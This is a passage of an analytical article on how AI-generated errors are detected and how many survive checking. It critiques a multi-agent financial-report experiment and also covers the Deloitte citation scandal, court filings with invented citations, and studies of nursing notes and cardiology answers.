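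The test used 140 questions about real company filings. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The Boeing error is an illustration and, at 12.8%, is smaller than the errors the program was set to plant.

A GPT-4o judge and a program then checked each agent's output. The judge had no source to consult, so it could only look for implausible claims. The program compared the numbers with the right answers, the supporting evidence and the Researcher's original text.

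| Output checked | Errors the judge found | Errors the program found | Errors found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Little changed after the Writer finished, because the Reviewer mostly edits. For 70.5% of the errors, at least one check detected the error at every stage.

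Singh and Pawar attribute the decline to the changes of form, which make a wrong figure harder to recognize. But some figures may have been dropped, because a short text can't include everything. In a separate run without checks, which used a different model, 92.2% of the wrong figures were still in the Analyst's text and 65.9% in the Writer's. If the same thing happened here, some of the "missed" errors were no longer there to find. A growth rate calculated from a wrong figure can, however, remain in the text after the figure is dropped, which would be a hidden error of the kind the paper describes. The published rates don't distinguish hidden errors from errors that were no longer in the text.

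A stronger judge finds more errors at the first stage. Llama 3 70B, an older model, found 51.4% of the errors in the Researcher's output, and Qwen3.5, the best model tested, found 87.0%. The four models in this comparison found 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which often looked plausible. Singh and Pawar give no false alarm rate for any judge. They project that Qwen3.5's detection rate would fall to 60% to 65% by the last stage, but did not test this.

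### Moving the same check

For the placement test, Singh and Pawar ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash in three arrangements. The first had no checks, the second ran a number-matching program on the final text, and the third ran the same program after each of the three handoffs, at points the paper calls gates. When a gate found a wrong figure, it attached an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected one.

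| Result | No checks | Check at the end | Check after each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final text | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, its end check could detect errors but not correct them, so the first two columns describe the same process run twice. The differences between them, 2.3 points in surviving errors and 0.28 in quality, are chance variation. The gated reports scored only 0.23 below the unchecked ones, so the gates may have lowered quality less than the paper's figure of 0.51 suggests.

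In an office, a failed final check would hold the report until someone fixed it. The earlier detection test can be used to estimate the effect. The comparison program still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so if someone removed all of those, at most 32.9% would remain. Moving the check earlier would then save at most about 17 percentage points, compared with the 42 in the paper. It could save less, because some of the errors the program missed may already have disappeared from the output. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different models and matching tolerances.

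The gates also matched numbers against reference values, which a company would not have for a new document. The company would have to compare each number with the filing itself. That is a reason to check early, because a program can search a filing for $71.2 billion but may not find a calculated figure such as 8.3% there.

Catching an error did not always lead to a correction. In 87 of the 266 cases caught (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not carry the right one forward, which left a gap in the text. Singh and Pawar count 54.0% of all the planted errors as corrected with gates and 26.6% as corrected with no checks, so only about half of the corrections made with gates can be credited to them. Correcting an error is easier in a form because software can replace the value in its field without relying on another model to follow a note. The paper suggests passing structured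 fields between agents instead of prose, but leaves that for future research.

### How many late errors a check can still catch

Three successive gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of errors. Singh and Pawar treat the share each gate missed as the chance that an error escapes it. They conclude from the last figure that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable once they are embedded in prose.

The confidence intervals show a problem with this reading. The interval for the last gate, 7.5% to 13.9%, is about what 346 errors would give. It would be roughly twice as wide if the rate covered only the 85 or so wrong figures still in the Writer's text. The published rates therefore seem to count all the planted errors at every gate, including those that had already gone. Dividing by the errors still present gives a different result:

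| Gate | Wrong figures still in the text, of all planted | Caught, of all planted | Caught, of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

If a gate flags only figures still in the text, the last gate caught about 43% of what it could have. That is much lower than 78%, but it doesn't support the claim that late errors are nearly unrecoverable.

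The later gates caught only five errors that the first had missed, bringing the total to 266. So most of the figures they flagged were ones that the first gate had already flagged and an agent had kept. All three gates used the same program, so this doesn't show that the missed errors had become harder to find. If a program can't match "$71.2B" to 71,200 in a table in millions, it will probably fail at every stage.

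These overlaps also undermine the paper's formula for predicting survival, which multiplies the chances of escape:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%

Multiplying the gates' miss rates is valid only if each rate is measured on the errors that escaped the earlier gates. In the experiment, 23.1% of errors escaped all three gates and 16.2% remained in the final text.

Singh and Pawar advise anyone with limited resources to prioritize the first gate. That is plausible, but they did not test the first gate alone. Compared with the run without checks, the share of wrong figures in the text was 22 percentage points lower after the first gate and 41 points lower after the second. The second gate's repeated notes may have led agents to drop figures they had kept the first time.

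### Errors that enter late

Every planted error was present from the first stage, so the first gate had a chance to catch all of them. Real errors can enter at any step. In the Boeing example, the Writer gives supply chain disruptions as a cause, although nothing in the example supports this. A check on the Researcher's figures could not catch this claim, because the Writer had not yet added it.

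Checking values before they change form therefore doesn't replace a final check on the finished output. Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before a system writes anything to lasting memory. For the drills invoice, that means looking up PO-7719 before the number enters the ledger. Checks this simple add little delay. The three gates added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took three to five seconds.

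### An Australian government report

The errors in the consulting firm Deloitte's report for the Australian government seem to have entered late. According to a letter released by the Department of Finance, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations engaged Deloitte on 23 December 2024 to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. Emails and letters that the employment department released under freedom of information law show when most of the later events happened.

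| Date | Event | Days since the final report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Department staff list 12 formatting faults in the draft | −3 |
| 4 July | Deloitte's final report | 0 |
| 14 August | The department publishes the report | 41 |
| 22 August | A journalist sends the department an academic's concerns about nonexistent works | 49 |
| 27 August | The journalist asks about an invented quotation from a judge | 54 |
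| 8 September | The department asks for A$97,587.11 back | 66 |
| 26 September | Deloitte sends corrected versions | 84 |
| 3 October | The department publishes the corrected report | 91 |
| 8 October | Officials tell a Senate hearing that Deloitte has refunded the money | 96 |
| 3 February 2026 | The department publishes a further corrected version | 214 |

Christopher Rudge, an outside academic at the University of Sydney, found the first errors in Deloitte's report (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

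The staff who examined the draft on 1 July also looked at the references. Their list, in a second set of emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, has nine items about broken links and three about page numbers. The references to Crawford's supposed books had no web address, so a test for broken links could not catch them, but searching the publisher's catalogue could have. The report also gave the court case Amato a citation number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. A program that compared the name with the number would have caught this error and the false citation in *Ayinde*.

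If the academic worked from the published version, he must have noticed the problem between 14 and 22 August. That was at least 41 days after the final report but at most eight days after outsiders could read it, so the time to discovery depended heavily on who had access. The full detection time also includes the days between the model's output and the final report, but the records don't include that number.

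The errors were found in stages. On the day of the first inquiry, Deloitte proposed telling the journalist that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation. A later reference check in the department's records lists 59 entries as needing review. Some of these are repeats and others only have a wrong date or a missing co-author, so 59 is not a count of hallucinations.

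According to the department's letter of 8 September, Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case, and that these tools had likely contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but said Deloitte had not told it that AI caused the citation errors. Checking only the analysis would have missed errors introduced in the footnotes.

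The refund was about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract price. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologized and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. News of the errors was also slow to spread within the government. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Department of Finance told the Senate hearing that it had learned of the errors from the media.

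The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records the February 2026 update but doesn't describe the corrections, which may or may not have involved hallucinations.

### False citations in court filings

Court decisions often show who found an error, but it is harder to tell when they found it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana personal injury case in which a lawyer used the chatbot Claude to draft a brief. After a law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. On 18 May 2026, he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered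 him to take a three-hour course.

The early check worked in this case, but nobody repeated it after the correction. The seven quotations may have been left over from the first draft or been new. The article gives the date of the judge's order but not of the filing, so it doesn't show how long detection took.

An error can also persist after someone finds it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a submission that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the opposing lawyers and the court challenged the citations. The lawyers at first defended them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

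How long it takes to find an error may depend on whether it harms someone who can see it. Court filings get unusually close attention because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for faults and judges have to rule on the arguments. Many other structured tasks have no opponent looking for faults. A supplier who is paid £420 for a £240 invoice may say nothing, although one who is paid £140 will probably complain.

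Lawyers can also run the check before filing. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing AI-assisted work with court records. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a change to court rules requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and are cited accurately. Neither the tools nor the rule would reveal an error introduced after the check, as could have happened in Louisiana.

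### Errors that nobody has found

Charlotin's database is the main running count of these cases. It had 206 in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, but it also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

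A false citation that nobody noticed can't appear in such a database. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives two other reasons why cases are missing. Courts don't mention every false citation they spot, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

The count also depends on which cases qualify. The Straits Times reported that the database had 59 cases from Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker had reached 100 by late October 2026, but that tracker includes suspected as well as confirmed cases. The months between the two counts may also explain some of the difference.

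Robert reports that the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but delays in finding cases could explain part of the fall. The database grew by 879 cases between 17 May and 23 November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates and the second quarter's cases were evenly spread, only about 700 of the added cases were decided in that period. The other 180 or so would be older cases added late, and the counts for the latest quarters may also rise as more cases are found.

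Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". We can't tell from the database whether that is true, because it doesn't show how many filings contain AI-written text or how many false citations go unnoticed.

The same gap distorts any average detection time calculated from known cases. Suppose a model invents 100 references, and readers find 30 within a month and 10 more over the next five months, leaving 60 undetected. Detection looks fast among the 40 known errors, because 75% of them were found within a month, but only 30% of all 100 were found that quickly. The median detection time for all 100 is unknown, because more than half are still undetected after six months.

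Neither Singh and Pawar's experiment nor Charlotin's database gives a typical detection time in ordinary use. The Deloitte and court records don't either, since each describes an error that became public. A company could estimate its own detection time by recording when the model wrote each value and when someone discovered it was wrong. It would also need to audit random older records to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered. It could then report the share of all errors found within a day, a month and six months, instead of an average that leaves out the undiscovered ones.

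Calendar time matters most for an error that the model repeats, because each day adds more wrong records:

wrong records = records a day × share with the error × days until discovery

If a company processes 10,000 records a day and the same invented order number appears in 0.1% of them, 10 wrong records enter the ledger daily. The company would have 10 records to correct if it found the error after one day, and 490 if it found it after 49 days, the time between Deloitte's final report and the journalist's first inquiry.

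## How many errors remain after checking?

Published figures give some idea of how many errors get past both the software and the reviewers. Ranking these figures is misleading because some studies count wrong claims, some count wrong fields, and others count documents with at least one error.

### Claims, fields and documents

Suppose a system gets 1% of fields wrong and each form has 20 fields. If the errors are independent, meaning that one wrong field doesn't make another more likely, then

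share of forms with at least one error = 1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The same system therefore has an error rate of 1% per field and 18% per form. With 100 fields per form, the per-form rate would be 63%.

Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of forms that contain an error. If 1% of fields are wrong, 100 forms of 20 fields contain 20 wrong values. Independent errors would affect about 18 of the forms, but if each affected form had four errors, only five would be affected. In the Leipzig study of surgical codes, there were roughly three nonexistent codes per affected output. Converting between per-field and per-form error rates therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

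OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows how much an error rate depends on the unit being counted. It gives two error rates for each of four models, all since superseded.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with at least one major wrong claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
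| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when measured by claim, but slightly worse when measured by response. One likely reason is that o3 made more claims per response. It averaged 7.7 correct claims and about 1.1 wrong ones, compared with 6.8 and 1.0 for GPT-4o.

The two columns also differ in how serious an error must be to count. At about 7.5 claims per response, a 4.5% claim error rate would put at least one wrong claim in 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses if errors were independent. The chart shows 4.8%, largely because the response column leaves out minor errors. A wrong total on a payment record is never minor, though a misspelled product description might be.

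### Error rates before checking

OpenAI's chart measures whether claims are true when a model can search the web. A ranking by the software company Vectara is closer to form filling because it measures whether a model's output is faithful to a text it was given. Each model summarizes the same unpublished articles, and Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as one hallucination, however many errors it contains.

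According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara's hallucination test uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated the results in May 2026. *Why AI Is Still Confidently Wrong* (2026), by the consultancy AlixPartners, gives a second-hand range of 3% to 14% for the best models' hallucination rates in summaries. An invoice is much shorter than most of the articles, but a form needs exact values where a summary can be vague.

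A detector's mistakes also affect the rate it reports. In the notation used earlier, with f as the false alarm rate,

measured rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

If 5% of summaries contain a hallucination, and the detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the summaries without one, it would flag about 8.8% of all summaries (4% correctly and 4.75% wrongly). More than half of its flags would be false alarms.

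AlixPartners also cites a failure rate of one in three for AI agents on structured tasks, and a study in which ChatGPT invented 69% of the references it proposed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 3% to 14% for summaries, because an agent can fail a task without stating anything false, and a single reference is a much smaller unit than a summary.

*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, had a factual error rate of 16.7% on OpenAI's internal benchmarks when set to reason only briefly, down from 53.6%. Blake doesn't say what the benchmarks test or which model had the 53.6% rate. He or she calls 16.7% a "residual error rate" and the minimum companies should expect in use. Neither description fits, because the article mentions no check on the answers, and a test made of hard questions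 can produce a higher error rate than ordinary work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety benchmark built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that its error rates don't represent average use. If Terra's benchmarks were similar, we could infer little about invoices from the 16.7% figure. Blake also cites a study in which an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%, but without a starting rate, we can't tell how many errors remained.

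### Nursing notes from speech

Nurses at China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan can dictate a note at the bedside instead of typing it later. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*. A speech recognizer transcribes the recording, and GPT-4o, an older model, sorts the content into four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The nurse then reviews the draft and sends it to the hospital's records.

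Su and colleagues tested 327 recordings from routine care. GPT-4o wrote notes from a human-written transcript, the output of a speech recognizer tuned on the hospital's own nursing speech, or the same recognizer's output before tuning. A GPT-4o judge then split each note into claims and checked them against the human-written transcript.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Average share of a note that was unsupported | Notes with at least one hallucination |
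|---|---|---|
| Person's transcript | 2.35% | 28 (8.56%) |
| Tuned recognizer | 2.51% | 26 (7.95%) |
| Untuned recognizer | 8.98% | 65 (20%) |

The paper's abstract reports a hallucination rate of 2.51%, but a nurse using the tuned system would find a hallucination in about one in 13 notes. When a person wrote the transcript, the speech recognizer couldn't have caused the errors, so the 28 affected notes reflect mistakes by either GPT-4o or the judge. The two-note difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

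With the untuned recognizer, some of the hallucinations were probably transcription errors that GPT-4o copied faithfully. If a nurse says 15 mg and the recognizer writes 50 mg, GPT-4o may copy the 50 into the note. A groundedness checker that compares the note with the recognizer's text would accept the wrong dose. Only the audio, or someone who remembers the dose, can reveal the error. Tuning prevented many of these errors by lowering the recognizer's error rate from 44.8% to 6.7%.

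The judge was the same model as the writer, so it may have accepted some of its own mistakes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that nurses did not formally count errors. The judge checked only for unsupported claims, so omissions didn't count. And because the researchers joined the four fields into one text before judging it, a true statement in the wrong field counted as correct. GPT-4o did make sorting mistakes, and with the tuned recognizer, its F1 score for whether the "action" field should have an entry was 0.77 out of 1.

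These are all rates for drafts. Su and colleagues rely on nurses' review to catch serious errors but did not measure how many remained afterward. In August 2025, nurses used the system for 65,417 notes. If the test rate held, about 5,200 of the drafts contained a hallucination.

If each affected draft had one error and nurses missed two-thirds of them, as physicians did in the simulated inbox, about 3,500 errors would remain. If review removed 88%, as it did for speech-recognition notes, about 620 would remain. The lower figure may be closer because a nurse has just dictated the note and knows what it should contain, but only a count of errors in the uploaded notes could confirm this.

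### Answers about heart disease

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, followed errors through to the final text. They wrote 160 questions about four European guidelines, 100 of them based on published cases of real patients. The errors arose naturally because the model answered from memory.

For each question, the system worked as follows:

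1. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines.
2. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into single claims.
3. Software fetched the five guideline passages most similar to each claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, contradicted it or did not settle the matter.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote any contradicted claims, and the check ran again, for up to three rounds.

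The researchers ran every question three times with each of four methods for storing and searching the guidelines, which gave 1,920 final answers. They then audited all 606 claims that the checker had flagged in its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) were hallucinations that contradicted the guidelines. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, so the checker was wrong to flag them. The other 87 agreed with another source or with a different version of the guideline.

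At the end, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still had a genuine error. They contained 49 wrong claims, down from 284, which is a fall by a factor of about six. Masimov and colleagues describe the fall as roughly tenfold, but they compare the 284 hallucinated claims with the 32 answers. Those 284 claims can have affected at most 284 answers, so the share of answers with an error fell from at most 14.8% to 1.7%.

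Seventeen of the 49 remaining errors came from the correction step. When the checker wrongly objects to a true claim, the rewriting model has to satisfy an objection the evidence doesn't support, and it may replace the true claim with a false one. This happened to 15 of the 75 distinct claims the checker flagged by mistake.

#### Errors that the checker accepted

The 1.7% includes only errors in claims that the checker still flagged at the end. To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing either model's verdict and found five wrong. After weighting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

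The error rate is small per claim (3.2%) but large per answer, because the system accepted 14,274 claims, or about 7.4 per answer. If errors are independent, about 21% of answers contain at least one accepted error (1 − 0.968⁷·⁴), far more than 1.7%. Given the confidence interval, anything from 5% to 40% is plausible. The figure would be lower if errors cluster in the same answers, and later rewriting may have changed some of the sampled claims, which came from the first pass. Even so, 1.7% is probably well below the true residual error rate.

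Claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted also stayed in the answers, and the doctor's sample did not include them. An invented detail could therefore remain in an answer if the guidelines don't cover its subject. PO-7719 is a similar case, because nothing printed on the invoice contradicts it.

The five accepted errors were small departures from the guidelines:

- Two answers put the threshold for a rapid heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170.
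- One gave a blood pressure target that left out 130, which the guideline includes.
- One upgraded a recommendation from class IIa, meaning that doctors should consider a treatment, to class I, meaning that the guideline recommends it.
- One widened the group of patients for whom exercise is low-risk.

Masimov and colleagues say that checking numbers and the strength of recommendations against the retrieved passages would have caught four of the five. They did not build or test this check, and it would work only if the search had found the right passage and the program could identify which number in it to compare. Still, 47 of the 59 distinct hallucinations that the audit confirmed were also wrong thresholds, wrong recommendation classes or changes to a recommendation's strength or logic, so the check seems worth testing.

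Repeating the whole process found more errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. These figures aren't direct detection rates, because each run appears to have started with a newly written answer, so an error that a run didn't flag may not have occurred in that run. The 59 also exclude any hallucination that no run flagged.

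The study has other limits. The same doctor approved the questions, confirmed the hallucinations and reviewed the accepted claims, and all the models that wrote or checked answers came from OpenAI. Answering from memory is also harder than reading a value from a document, so an invoice system would probably make fewer errors of this kind before any checking.

### Expected figures for depression screening

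For a more structured task, the system in *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to find evidence of depression in interviews and social media posts. Each item of evidence pairs a symptom with a quotation meant to support it. A check then rejects items whose quotation doesn't appear in the source or doesn't support the symptom. The paper reports that 7.6% of items were unsupported without this check and 1.9% with it.

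Probably no one measured these values. The heading of their table begins "Expected robustness analysis", and two other table headings in the paper also begin with "Expected". Saidi and Almulla discuss the values as results but don't state how many items they examined or who judged them.

The formula for the rate divides the number of unsupported items the model generated by the number of all generated items that assert or deny a symptom. A check that runs after generation can't change either number, so the formula gives the same rate with or without the check. The 1.9% must have a different denominator, which the paper doesn't define.

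The paper reports a separate evaluation in which three mental health specialists, one of them a co-author, rated how well the source supported 120 pieces of extracted evidence. The average rating was 4.20 out of 5. The average could be that high even with some serious errors, so it can't confirm the 1.9%. Unless Saidi and Almulla publish the counts, it is safer to treat 7.6% and 1.9% as projections.

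### How layers combine

Most organizations would use more than one check. If every error that a layer detects gets corrected, the share of errors that remain after two layers is

share remaining = m₁ × m₂

where m₁ is the share of all errors that the software misses and m₂ is the share of *those* errors that reviewers also miss. The second definition matters because reviewers may do worse on the errors that get past the software than on errors in general.

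Suppose the software misses 20% of errors and reviewers miss 40% of errors overall. If their misses are independent, reviewers also miss 40% of the errors the software missed, so 8% of all errors remain (0.20 × 0.40). If reviewers instead miss 70% of the errors the software missed, 14% remain. If 50 of 1,000 fields are wrong, the software misses ten, of which reviewers miss four in the first case and seven in the second.

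The second case is likely because software removes errors that a clerk would also notice, such as GBR, and leaves plausible ones, such as a real code for the wrong operation.

The cardiology study offers some evidence about using two automatic checkers. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the claims again using the same passages. It also flagged 82% of the genuine hallucinations that the first checker had flagged. It rejected three of the five wrong claims that the first checker had accepted, so the researchers suggested that combining the two would catch most of the remaining errors.

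That overstates the benefit, because the doctor reviewed every accepted claim that GPT-5.4 disputed but fewer than a third of the others. After weighting for this, GPT-5.4 caught only about 32% of the errors that the first checker had missed. This estimate is very rough because it rests on five errors. Still, the gap between 82% and 32% is what we would expect if the two models tend to miss the same things. Both models also used the same passages, so a failed search would mislead both.

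Even so, reviewing the disputed claims was a good use of the doctor's time. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of the 300 accepted claims it judged, and three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims that the doctor reviewed. Reviewing only the disputed claims, fewer than 4% of those accepted, would therefore find about a third of the remaining errors.

A second check can also reduce false alarms if the system rewrites a claim only when both models flag it. GPT-5.4 agreed with 383 of the 606 original flags, and 234 of those were genuine. Precision would rise from 47% to 61%, and the system would rewrite fewer true claims. But 50 of the 284 genuine hallucinations would go uncorrected.

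The arrangement of the layers matters as much as their detection rates. The 8% figure assumes that reviewers read everything the software passed. If they read only the fields the software flags, they never see the ten errors it missed. They confirm and correct 60% of the 40 flagged errors, or 24. That leaves 26 of the original 50 errors, or 52%, with the same detection rates.

An organization can measure m₂ directly by testing reviewers on errors that its software missed. Testing them on the full mix of errors would measure the 40% instead and make the combined system look safer than it is.

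### Comparing rates before and after checking

In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, 28% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were wrong before checking, a figure inferred from its accuracy and its score under the penalty for wrong answers. When the system withheld answers that the model judged inconsistent, it still gave wrong answers to about 9% of all questions.

| Task | Unit | Model and year | Check | Rate before | Rate after | Errors |
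|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology questions | Answers with a flagged, genuine error | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Second model, then rewriting | At most 14.8% | 1.7% | Natural |
| Cardiology questions | Claims accepted by the checker | GPT-5.4, 2026 | Second model | Not measured | 3.2% | Natural |
| Receipts | Fields the system fills in | Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Blank if the score is low | 51% | 9.6% | Natural |
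| Factual questions | All questions | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | No answer if two attempts disagree | 28% | 9% | Natural |
| Nursing notes | Notes with a hallucination | GPT-4o, 2024 | Nurse's review | 7.95% | Not measured | Natural |
| Financial reports | Planted errors still in the final text | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Program after each handoff | 60.7%, with no checks | 16.2% | Planted |

Researchers planted the errors counted in the last row, so 16.2% is the share of those errors that remained after checking, not the share of figures in a report that were wrong. A system that makes few errors could leave the same share of them uncorrected and still produce accurate reports.

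The results for receipts and factual questions improve partly because the system gives fewer answers. On receipts, it filled in only 31.8% of fields. Wrong values fell from 51% to about 3% of all fields, but correct values also fell, from 49% to about 29%. The true error rates were lower than these because the automatic labels marked some correct fields as wrong.

The nursing system is the only one in the table that was in daily use when the researchers studied it, but its error rate after review is missing. The hospital could measure this rate by comparing a random sample of uploaded notes with the original recordings and counting omissions and misplaced entries as well as unsupported claims.
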